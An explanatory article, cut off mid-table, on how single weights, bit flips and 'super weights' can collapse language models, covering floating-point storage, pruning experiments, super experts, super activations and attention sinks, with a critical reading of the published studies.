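# Single weights and bit flips that change a neural network's behavior

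## Weights, stored bits and what counts as a small change

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of learned numbers called weights. An image classifier may have a few million weights, while a large language model, a network that predicts and generates text, has billions. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments. They are then stored in a file and loaded into a computer's memory, and like other data they can change. An engineer can overwrite a single weight on purpose. Because each weight is stored as a short string of bits, faulty hardware can also change one by accidentally flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. One well-known cause is Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighboring rows.

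Most changes of this kind have little effect. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in 48 image classifiers, and for many of the networks even 100,000 reversals did not consistently lower accuracy. But reversing the signs of two specifically selected weights cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, by 99.8 percent. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one weight from Llama-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, and the model produced gibberish. When they kept that weight and deleted 7,000 of the model's largest weights instead, accuracy fell by no more than a few percentage points.

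So the size of a change to the weights may not match the size of its effect. The degree of mismatch depends on how one defines a small change and on where the changed weight sits in the computation.

### From weights to text

Weights stay fixed while a network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they differ from one input to the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a prompt changes a language model's activations but not its weights. A badly worded prompt therefore harms only one conversation, while an altered weight stays in place for every later input until someone reloads the original.

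Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Llama-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token's vector separately. The model then turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

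The feed-forward block expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to its old length. In the original transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in an earlier draft of their textbook, 512 numbers became 2,048 and then 512 again. Current models such as Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral have a version with three weight matrices. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making this part of the computation cheaper, gives the formula:

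FFN(x) = (x W_up ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate)) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. The last matrix, W_down, is the down projection. Each of its inputs is the product of two computed numbers, so an input can be very large when both numbers are large.

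A skip connection carries the block's input past the block unchanged and adds the block's output to it. Jurafsky and Martin describe the result as a stream that runs through the whole model, which each component reads from and adds to. A number that an early block adds stays in the stream unless another block adds a number that cancels it. Before each attention layer and each feed-forward block, layer normalization takes a copy of the token's vector, subtracts the average of its entries and divides by their standard deviation.

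To say how much damage a change has done, one needs a score. For language models the usual one is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. If the model assigns probability P to a text of n tokens, then

perplexity = P^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the score depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, which makes different models hard to compare. A damaged model and its intact version cut text the same way, so their scores can be compared directly. But perplexity is an average over a text, so a damaged model could keep a good average on ordinary text while behaving quite differently on some rare input.

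Pruning and quantization, two common kinds of deliberate change, both come from the effort to make models smaller. Pruning sets a weight to zero, which removes its contribution. Engineers mostly prune small weights, on the theory that these matter least, but researchers can also set a single weight to zero and run the network to see what it can no longer do. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Its simplest form, round-to-nearest, divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group into equal steps and stores each weight as the number of the nearest step. One exceptionally large weight, an outlier, stretches the range and widens the steps, so every other weight in the group loses precision. Yu and colleagues note that a common remedy is to use smaller groups, so that each outlier affects fewer weights.

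Pruning one weight sets it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Quantization slightly changes almost all the weights, and models often tolerate it well.

### How a computer stores a weight

Pruning and quantization follow the arithmetic of the weights. A bit flip follows the arithmetic of the storage format, which is a different matter. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that together spell a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that spell a whole number m. They stand for the value

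(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

The sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale, and the mantissa sets its exact value within that scale. The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0, since 2^(126 − 127) is one half. In binary, 126 is 01111110, and flipping the first of these bits changes e to 254 and the value to 2^127. The table shows what other single flips do to 0.5.

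| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Last mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |

Every row shows a one-bit change. The change in the last row moves the weight by about 6 × 10^−8, less than rounding errors in ordinary use. The second exponent bit is 1 in this weight, and flipping it to 0 shrinks the weight to nearly zero, which effectively prunes it. The top exponent bit has the largest effect. It is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in absolute value, and most weights in a trained network are far smaller than that. Flipping it multiplies ordinary nonzero weights below 1 by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and turns a stored zero into 2.

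Numbers between 1 and 2 have e = 127, and the flip turns this into 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the code that marks an undefined result. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates exponent flips with the number 1.5 and gives the result as about 3.1 × 10^38, but the correct result is "not a number". This matters because any sum that includes "not a number" is itself "not a number", whereas an enormous finite value may still disappear if a later step multiplies it by zero.

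Language models are more often stored in 16-bit formats, and the effect of a flip depends on the format. Bfloat16 keeps all eight exponent bits but only seven mantissa bits, so flipping the top exponent bit still turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, while flipping the last mantissa bit changes 0.5 by about 0.004. The older half-precision format has five exponent bits, so the same exponent flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is far smaller but still huge for a weight.

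Bit flips have milder effects on weights stored as integers. Quantized models often store each weight as an 8-bit integer, together with a step size that gives the value of one unit. In the usual signed encoding, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1, or −123, while flipping its lowest bit gives 4. With a step size of 0.001, the first flip moves the weight from 0.005 to −0.123. This is a large change for that weight, but the result cannot leave the range that eight bits can express, from −0.128 to 0.127. Floating-point storage also limits how far a flip can move a weight, but the limit, about 10^38, is too high to offer any protection.

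### Four measures of a change

When someone describes a change to a network as small, they could have any of four quantities in mind.

The simplest measure of a change's size is the number of weights altered. For hardware faults, the natural measure is the number of bits altered. Galil and colleagues define a k-bit flip as reversing the bits at k distinct positions among all the bits that encode the weights, and leaving the rest unchanged. A model with 7 billion weights in 32-bit format has 224 billion such positions. A third measure is the largest change to any single weight. The last is the total size of the change, measured by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight.

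These measures can give very different results. For example, one could make any of four changes to an imaginary model with 7 billion 32-bit weights, which are typically about 0.02 in absolute value.

| Change | Weights altered | Bits altered | Largest single change | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set one weight of 0.02 to zero | 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Flip that weight's sign bit | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
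| Flip that weight's top exponent bit | 1 | 1 | 6.8 × 10^36 | 6.8 × 10^36 |
| Round every weight to the nearest 0.001 | almost 7 billion | tens of billions | 0.0005 | about 24 |

The exponent flip changes one bit in one weight, so it is the smallest possible change by either count. By the other two measures it is extremely large, since the norm of all the model's original weights together is only about 1,700. Rounding, by contrast, changes nearly every weight by a small amount.

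A headline such as "one flipped bit destroys a model" should therefore be read with care. Flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can change its value from 0.02 to a number larger than the count of atoms in a human body. A change that large in the weight makes a large change in the output mathematically unsurprising.

In the first row, by contrast, setting one weight of ordinary size to zero is a small change by all four measures (the 16 bits that change are the ones that were not already 0). If that can wreck a model, the explanation has to come from what the network does with the weight, not from a quirk of number formats.

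### What a changed weight does to the output

Yu and colleagues write the down projection as a sum. For token i, output j is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

Here X_ik is the k-th number that enters the down projection for that token, and W_jk is the weight that connects input k to output j. Now let W_jk change by an amount d. All the other terms in the sum stay as they were, so output j changes by exactly

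d × X_ik

and the layer's other outputs do not change at all. No approximation is involved, however large d may be, as long as the numbers stay finite. Pruning a weight w means d = −w, so the output moves by −w times the input. Flipping its sign means d = −2w, which moves the output twice as far. And since the same matrix serves every token in the text, the one altered weight acts on all of them, each time in proportion to that token's own input.

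The effect of changing a weight depends on the input it multiplies. Pruning a weight of 0.02 (setting it to zero) changes the output by 0.01 if the input is 0.5, but by 10 if the input is 500. If the input is zero, even a weight of 10^36 contributes nothing to the output.

The same sum explains why deleting most single weights has little effect. In Llama-7B, each output of a down projection is the sum of 11,008 terms. If the terms are of similar size and their signs are mixed, the sum will typically be about 105 times as large as any one of them (105 is roughly the square root of 11,008). Deleting one term then changes the output by about 1 percent of its usual size, and that output is one of 4,096 in one of dozens of blocks. The estimate fails when a single product dominates the sum, as Yu and colleagues found at the weight they call a super weight.

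Changes also interact. Galil and colleagues work this out for a convolution kernel, a small grid of weights that an image network slides across a picture to detect features such as edges. If the signs of two weights in one kernel flip, its output changes by

−2 (w_i x_i + w_j x_j)

and the two parts can have opposite signs. Imagine a crude edge detector with the weights 1 and −1, looking at two pixels that both have brightness 0.8. There is no edge, and the output is 0. After one sign flip the output is −1.6, a strong false signal. After both flips it is 0 again. Neighboring pixels in natural pictures do tend to be alike, so this is not a contrived case. A count of flipped bits cannot even put two changes in order of severity.

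The skip connection adds the shift in output j to the stream, which carries it to every later block and on toward the text or label that the user sees. Those blocks receive a normalized copy of the stream, and normalization can both shrink a disturbance and spread it. Suppose one entry in a vector of 4,096 becomes enormous while the others stay modest. Layer normalization brings that entry to about 64, however large it was, because dividing by the standard deviation caps it near the square root of the vector's length. The same division squeezes the other 4,095 entries close to a single value and nearly erases the information they held. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of very large activations in language models, describes this outcome, in which normalization maps the affected tokens to sparse, near-constant vectors.

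In its last step, the model turns its final vector into probabilities for the next token. A modest shift can change which token ranks first if the top two were almost level, but not if the first had a wide lead. If the order changes, the text from there on may differ.

This last influence can be estimated when the change d is small enough. Let g_ij be the rate at which the model's error changes with output Y_ij. The error then changes by roughly d × Σ_i X_ik g_ij, summed over the tokens i. Training uses the same approximation to determine whether to increase or decrease each weight. The approximation assumes that the network responds linearly, so it is useless for a change as large as an exponent flip.

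The effect of changing one weight thus depends on the size of the change, the size of the input that the weight multiplies, and how the rest of the network propagates the result. The four measures of a change capture at most the first of these. In the Llama-7B comparison, deleting 7,000 of the largest weights did far less harm than deleting the super weight, even though it was the larger change by all four measures. It altered more weights and more bits, and because some of the 7,000 were larger than the super weight, the largest single change and the norm were also larger.

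## Super weights: single parameters a language model cannot lose

A super weight is a single weight whose removal destroys a language model's ability to generate text. Removing a weight means setting it to zero and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The definition doesn't depend on size, and the Llama-7B comparison showed that a weight can be larger than the super weight and still be dispensable.

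*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) gives an example of the failure in Llama-7B. Given the prompt "my favorite condiment is", the intact model continues with mustard and comments on the taste. When the super weight is set to zero, the model outputs a short string of punctuation, Greek letters and a Chinese character.

In a paper first posted in 2024, Yu and colleagues at Apple and the University of Notre Dame measured the damage by testing Llama-7B intact, with only the super weight set to zero, and with the 7,000 largest other weights set to zero instead. They measured perplexity on two collections of text and accuracy on seven zero-shot tests, in which the model answers questions without first seeing worked examples. The table shows both perplexities and some of the accuracy scores, in percent. The last column gives the expected score from random guessing.

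| Test | Intact | Super weight at zero | 7,000 others at zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 | |
| C4 perplexity | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 | |
| Lambada | 73.5 | 0.5 | 69.9 | about 0 |
| SciQ | 94.6 | 39.4 | 94.4 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.3 | 39.6 | 74.8 | about 25 |
| PIQA | 78.7 | 59.9 | 78.5 | 50 |
| Average of all seven tests | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 | about 29 |

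The damaged model averaged 35 percent across seven tests, a little above the 29 percent expected from guessing, and it stayed well above chance on SciQ. It scored zero only on Lambada, the one test that gives no list of answers and requires the model to supply the last word of a passage itself. Yu and colleagues describe a larger loss than these scores show. They write that accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and their introduction puts the average at effectively zero.

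Nobody has set a threshold for how high perplexity must rise before a weight counts as "super". This hardly matters for Llama-7B, where perplexity rises from 6.08 to 1,211, but it matters for some of the models below.

### Where super weights lie and how researchers find them

Yu and colleagues published a directory of 21 super weights in nine open models with about 1 billion to 30 billion weights each. Four of the models (Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B) have a single super weight each. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has the most entries, with six.

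All 21 super weights are in down projections, and 18 of them are in blocks 1 to 4, counting from 0. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one in block 24 of 32, so the paper's claim that super weights always lie in an early layer is not quite right. When a model has several super weights, they tend to add to the same entry of the stream, as all four do in OLMo-7B and all three do in Llama-30B.

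Super weights seem to stay where they are after further training. Yu and colleagues found them at their original positions in two models that had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two super weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a more drastically changed descendant of Llama-2-7B that answers questions about images. One is at the position the directory gives for Llama-2-7B.

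Testing billions of weights one by one would take billions of runs, so Yu and colleagues look at activations instead. When an unusually large input is multiplied by an unusually large weight and the product dominates the output, both the input and the output of the down projection contain a spike. The output spike is the super activation, which then persists through most of the model. One run on one prompt shows which layers have both spikes, and each pair of spikes points to a candidate weight.

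One prompt may not be enough to find super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights appeared for every passage, which suggests a stable property of the model. But 58 appeared at least once, and the directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B. Wesel found that in other models, some spikes appeared with the prompt Yu and colleagues had used as a demonstration but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts. Spikes can therefore narrow the search, but only removing a candidate shows whether it is a super weight.

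### The replication of 2026, and a score that hides the damage

Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services mainly wanted to know whether super weights can be trained on their own, but they first repeated the removal experiment. In five models, they zeroed the weights at positions they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
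|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

Guessing scores about 25 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, and 50 percent on Winogrande, where each question has two. The formula for perplexity gives an infinite value when the model assigns a text a probability of zero.

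Mistral-7B is the clearest confirmation, because removing its one published weight sent perplexity to infinity and scores on both tests to chance. The other rows show that a model cannot lose a certain handful of weights, but not whether removing just one of them would have been enough. The source of some positions is also unclear. Neither the original paper's directory nor the copy on Apple's research website includes a Llama-3 model. For the two OLMo models, the replication attributes the positions to a ranking by size in its methods section but to the directory in its results section.

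OLMo-7B is an exception. It still answered 60.5 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, mostly because of how such tests are scored. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer and only needs to rank the correct one highest.

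Suppose an intact model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.6 and each of three wrong answers 0.1, and the damage lowers these to 0.00003 and 0.00001. The model's multiple-choice score does not change, because the right answer is still the most probable of the four. But when the model writes freely, it picks from its whole vocabulary, and the right answer will almost never appear because nearly all the probability is now on irrelevant tokens.

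Wesel removed the super weights from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model from Alibaba, and it still scored above chance on a sample of 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But when asked in a chat what to order at a noodle restaurant, it produced rows of asterisks. The exam score came from comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and the right letter can be more probable than the other three even when all four are very improbable.

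This still does not explain why OLMo-7B kept so much more of its score than the others. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more spare capacity, but in their own table, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large and their scores fell to chance. A simpler possible explanation is that they zeroed only two of OLMo-7B's four listed super weights. They did not test zeroing all four.

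### Whether every language model has super weights

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections of five models that the directory does not cover: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three newer Llama models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B). Perplexity stayed the same to two decimals in four models and fell from 24.08 to 24.04 in Gemma, and no accuracy score changed by more than about half a point. They therefore conclude in their abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

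The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers did not look for activation spikes in these five models. They picked weights by size, and Yu and colleagues had already shown in Llama-7B that very large weights can be harmless to remove. The null results do clearly show that size does not identify super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reach 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet the Qwen model still worked without them. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that a search by spikes may find critical positions that a ranking by size misses.

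Su and colleagues had already done that search for one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B. Using the spike method, they found four weights, all in one down projection near the start of the model. When they set these four to zero, the model answered a simple equation by endlessly repeating meaningless fragments. When they set randomly chosen weights to zero instead, it solved the equation. This is a sample answer, not a benchmark score, but the failure is clear. So Llama-3.2-1B does depend on a few single weights, even though it appears in the replication as a model without the effect.

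In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived, without removing any weights, which part of the down projection produces the very large activations in Llama-3.2-1B. They found that almost all of the effect comes through a single column, the set of weights that multiply one particular input. That column contains all four of the weights that Su and colleagues found.

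It is less certain that Llama-3.2-1B has a super weight in the strict sense, meaning a single weight whose loss is enough to break the model, because Su and colleagues report only what happened when all four were removed. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment, on activations instead of weights, which suggests that the number removed matters. The researchers forced activations to zero for every input, adding more in order of how strongly each reacted to noise in the input, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with up to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 activations, most of them outputs of down projections.

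The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B broke down only when four activations were silenced together. Its perplexity started at 17.9. Silencing any one of the four raised it to at most 18.5, any three to at most 24.9, and all four to about 1.6 million. A version of DeepSeek-R1 built on a 70-billion-weight Llama showed a similarly abrupt drop in the probability of a single answer. Asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one activation silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

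Silencing an activation at the output of a down projection removes a whole sum of products, while removing a weight removes only one of those products. Qin and colleagues did not test weights, but if a model performs almost as well without an entire output, losing one weight that feeds that output should do little harm. Some newer models may therefore depend on a small group of weights without depending on any one of them.

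Among the five models with null results, Qwen2.5-1.5B is the most likely to have no super weights at all. Qin and colleagues had to silence 11 activations in it, and perplexity then rose only from 12.4 to 401. A second hint comes from *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which checked 24 recent open models for super activations. It used a common criterion that an activation must exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty models met it. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, because its activations are generally so large that even a peak of 7,968 was only about 570 times the median. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models also failed, because their activations are modest everywhere.

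A super weight works by producing a super activation, so the 20 models that passed are more promising places to look for one than the four that failed. But Chen and colleagues only took measurements and did not remove any weights. For most models released since 2025, no one has tested whether any single weight is indispensable.

### Super experts

Many recent language models, unlike Llama-7B, use a mixture-of-experts design. Each block has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts in all. Most experts are idle for most tokens, so such a model might seem to have no single point of failure.

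Su and colleagues found super experts in mixture-of-experts models. They count an expert as super if the largest output of its down projection is in the top 0.5% among all experts and exceeds a tenth of the largest value anywhere in the model, and if the expert is in a layer where super activations form. By this definition, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 super experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 2 out of 1,782, and Mixtral-8x7B has 1 out of 256. The same experts qualified whether the input was English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or computer code, and further training did not change the list.

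Su and colleagues tested the importance of these experts by making the model skip them whenever the router chose them. As controls, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers. The next table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, the average score on nine standard tests, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing.

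| Model | Experts skipped | Perplexity | Average of nine tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Skipping random experts moved the averages by less than 0.2 points. Large outputs alone do not explain the difference, just as a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found three more experts with extreme outputs, and skipping them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

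The losses in the table are serious, but accuracy collapsed on tasks that require long written reasoning. Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode fell from 88.0 to 1.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 80 percent to zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It repeated the same sentences until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, fell from 97.6 to 4.0 percent on MATH-500 when Su and colleagues skipped its ten super experts.

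Perplexity, like multiple-choice tests, can miss a breakdown in generation. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which alone would suggest moderate damage. This is probably because perplexity scores each prediction given correct preceding text, whereas a model that is writing continues from its own output, and its errors compound over thousands of tokens.

The DeepSeek-R1 result also has a weaker control than the others. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Ten experts drawn at random from 15,677 would rarely include a shared expert, so the comparison is largely between always-active experts and mostly idle ones.

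An expert is much larger than a single weight. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B consists of three matrices with 2,048 × 768 entries each, or about 4.7 million weights in total. Wesel calculates that the three super experts hold about 0.046 percent of the model's weights, while three single weights make up 0.00000001 percent. Finding super experts therefore did not settle whether these models have super weights.

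In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found one candidate super weight in each of the three super experts, and zeroing these three weights was enough to make the model repeat itself endlessly. Wesel, on Ceramic AI's blog, also applied the spike method to mixture-of-experts models and found super weights in the same three experts. Neither reports what happens when only one of the three weights is zeroed.

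Su and colleagues agree with Wesel that the damaged model produces nothing usable, but they disagree on how it fails. Su and colleagues observed text that never stopped, and concluded that the model could no longer determine where a text should end. In Wesel's tests, the model often ended its message immediately at ordinary settings, and Wesel had to raise the randomness of its word choice to get any text.

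Wesel's other results are the best evidence so far that super weights are not universal. Three other mixture-of-experts models also had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but they still wrote coherently after Wesel zeroed those weights. Unlike the replication's null results, these came from the original criterion. They are not conclusive, because in some cases large spikes remained after the removal without pointing to another candidate, and the method may have missed their source. Wesel guesses that training most such models penalizes any expert that handles too much of any small batch of text, while Qwen3's training balances the load only over much larger batches and so lets experts specialize more. Testing this would require training large models both ways, which Wesel did not attempt.

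## Why one weight can matter so much

A weight of ordinary size can matter a lot if its input is very large. In models with a super weight, such an input appears in nearly every text, usually on the first token, and the later blocks depend on the result.

### A large input meets the super weight

In an invented example, one output of a down projection is the sum of 11,008 products. If each product is about 0.001 in size and the signs are random, the sum is typically about 0.1. If one input is instead 100 and its weight is 1, their product is 100, roughly a thousand times the sum of all the others. Setting this weight to zero takes the output from about 100 to about 0.1, while setting any other weight to zero changes it by about 0.001. On a token where the same input is 0.001, setting the weight of 1 to zero also changes the output by only about 0.001.

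Llama-7B fits this pattern less well. When Yu and colleagues set its super weight to zero, the super activation shrank by 75 percent. The remaining quarter must come from other weights that feed the same output.

The large input arises from the multiplication inside the feed-forward layer. Suppose the normalized vector that enters the layer has one large entry, x. The gate matrix turns it into roughly g × x and the up matrix into roughly u × x, where g and u are weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so if g × x is large and positive, the down projection receives about g × u × x². A down-projection weight w turns this into

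w × g × u × x²

Doubling x therefore quadruples the output. Mao and colleagues proved a general version of this formula and demonstrated it in Llama-3.2-1B. On the first token, entry 894 of the vector averages 8.8, far above the other entries, and the layer's output reaches about 400. When they fed the layer random numbers, it produced a super activation if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries. In Llama-2-7B, they traced the effect mainly to two columns of the down projection, one of which contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues list.

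*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also derives a square, but from a particular combination of many entries instead of a single one. Its derivation assumes that SiLU leaves the whole set of gate values nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues checked six models and found this approximately true only in Llama-2-7B. Both accounts attribute the spike to one or two early feed-forward layers, but they differ on what triggers it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that super activations appear abruptly in one layer.

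The first token sets off the spike so reliably because it can attend only to itself, whereas later tokens in these models can also attend to earlier ones. The attention layer therefore applies the same fixed linear map to the first token in every text, which pushes its vector toward the trigger. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven models, and more than 98 percent produced a super activation there. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text, except for periods and line breaks, which attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

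### From the super activation to the next word

The skip connection adds the spike to the stream. The middle blocks add much smaller numbers to the same entry, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the super activation hardly changes. Near the end, another block cancels it by adding a number of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the second of the 32 blocks creates the spike and the thirty-first removes it. The super activation therefore influences the next word mainly through its effect on the blocks in between.

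Yu and colleagues measured that influence by comparing next-word probabilities with and without the super weight. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the most probable word was "the", at 9.0 percent. On average over 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and multiplied the period's by about 5 and the comma's by about 10. They conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, which are very common words that carry little meaning.

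This describes the output accurately, but it may not describe the super weight's specific function. A model that can no longer use the context has little basis for its predictions except how common each word is, and "the" and the comma are among the most common tokens in English. Many other kinds of severe damage might produce the same shift.

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the harm comes from losing the super activation. They removed the super weight from Llama-7B, then manually restored the super activation where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35.1 percent to about 50 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the intact model, and so recovered about 42 percent of the loss.

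That figure is probably too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the published scores after the repair match the intact model's to two decimals. This looks like a copying error, because recovery on other tests was only partial. On Lambada, for example, the repaired model scored 12.8 percent, against 73.5 for the intact one. Without the two matching tests, the recovery is about 31 percent. Perplexity on WikiText-2 fell only from 1,211 to 721, which undoes about a tenth of the damage on a logarithmic scale.

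The super weight also acts on every other token in the text, and restoring one number on one token does not correct the others. The super activation therefore explains part of the effect, and nobody has measured how the rest divides among the other tokens.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. In several models, a factor somewhat above 1 slightly improved average accuracy. Lambada and Winogrande scores rose consistently, while PIQA scores stayed level or fell a little. The gains are tiny, so the experiment mainly shows that the original value is not a finely tuned optimum.

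### What super activations do for the model

Sun, Chen and colleagues studied super activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), before anyone had traced them to single weights. In Llama-2-7B, the largest one averages about 2,560 and varies little between texts, while the median activation is about 0.2. Setting four super activations to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent, whereas doing the same to four ordinary activations did no harm.

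They then replaced the super activations with their averages over other texts, and performance stayed the same. The model therefore depends on a large number in that place, but the number carries almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues call it a bias, meaning a constant that enters the computation regardless of the input.

This constant has its clearest effect in the attention layers. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and the shares must add up to 1 even if none of those tokens is relevant. In most language models, a large part of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a token that draws attention regardless of its relevance an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that attention in Llama-2-7B concentrates on the tokens with super activations,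 starting in the block after those activations appear.

Normalization links the two by turning such a token into a near-constant vector, which a head can learn to score highly. Attention usually copies little content from a sink token, so a head can reduce its output by attending to the sink. In a hypothetical case, a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink that contributes almost nothing and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining tokens. If the sink disappears and those tokens share all the attention in the same proportions, the head's output becomes about ten times as large. Similar changes in many heads at once would plausibly ruin the model's text.

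Mao and colleagues tested the link in Llama-3.2-1B by overwriting entry 894 of the first token's vector just before the spike forms. The first token normally received 89 percent of the attention in the next block. At values of −7.5 or lower, its share dropped to about 46 percent and the super activation vanished. At values of −2.5 or higher, including zero, the share stayed near 89 percent. So a strongly negative value can switch the attention sink off, but the sink does not need the entry's usual large value, which fits poorly with the claim that this one entry controls everything.

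In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that large activations also control the scale of the other entries, because normalization shrinks all the others when one is very large. Their best evidence comes from a related kind of outlier, an entry of the residual stream that is large on almost every token. After normalization, the model multiplies each entry by a learned factor, usually close to 1. In one of their models, the factor for the outlier entry was as low as 0.004, which almost removed the entry after it had helped set the scale of the others.

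### Whether other designs remove the dependence

If super activations make up for something the standard design lacks, a different design should work without them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on models with 7 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens with one feature changed at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
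|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
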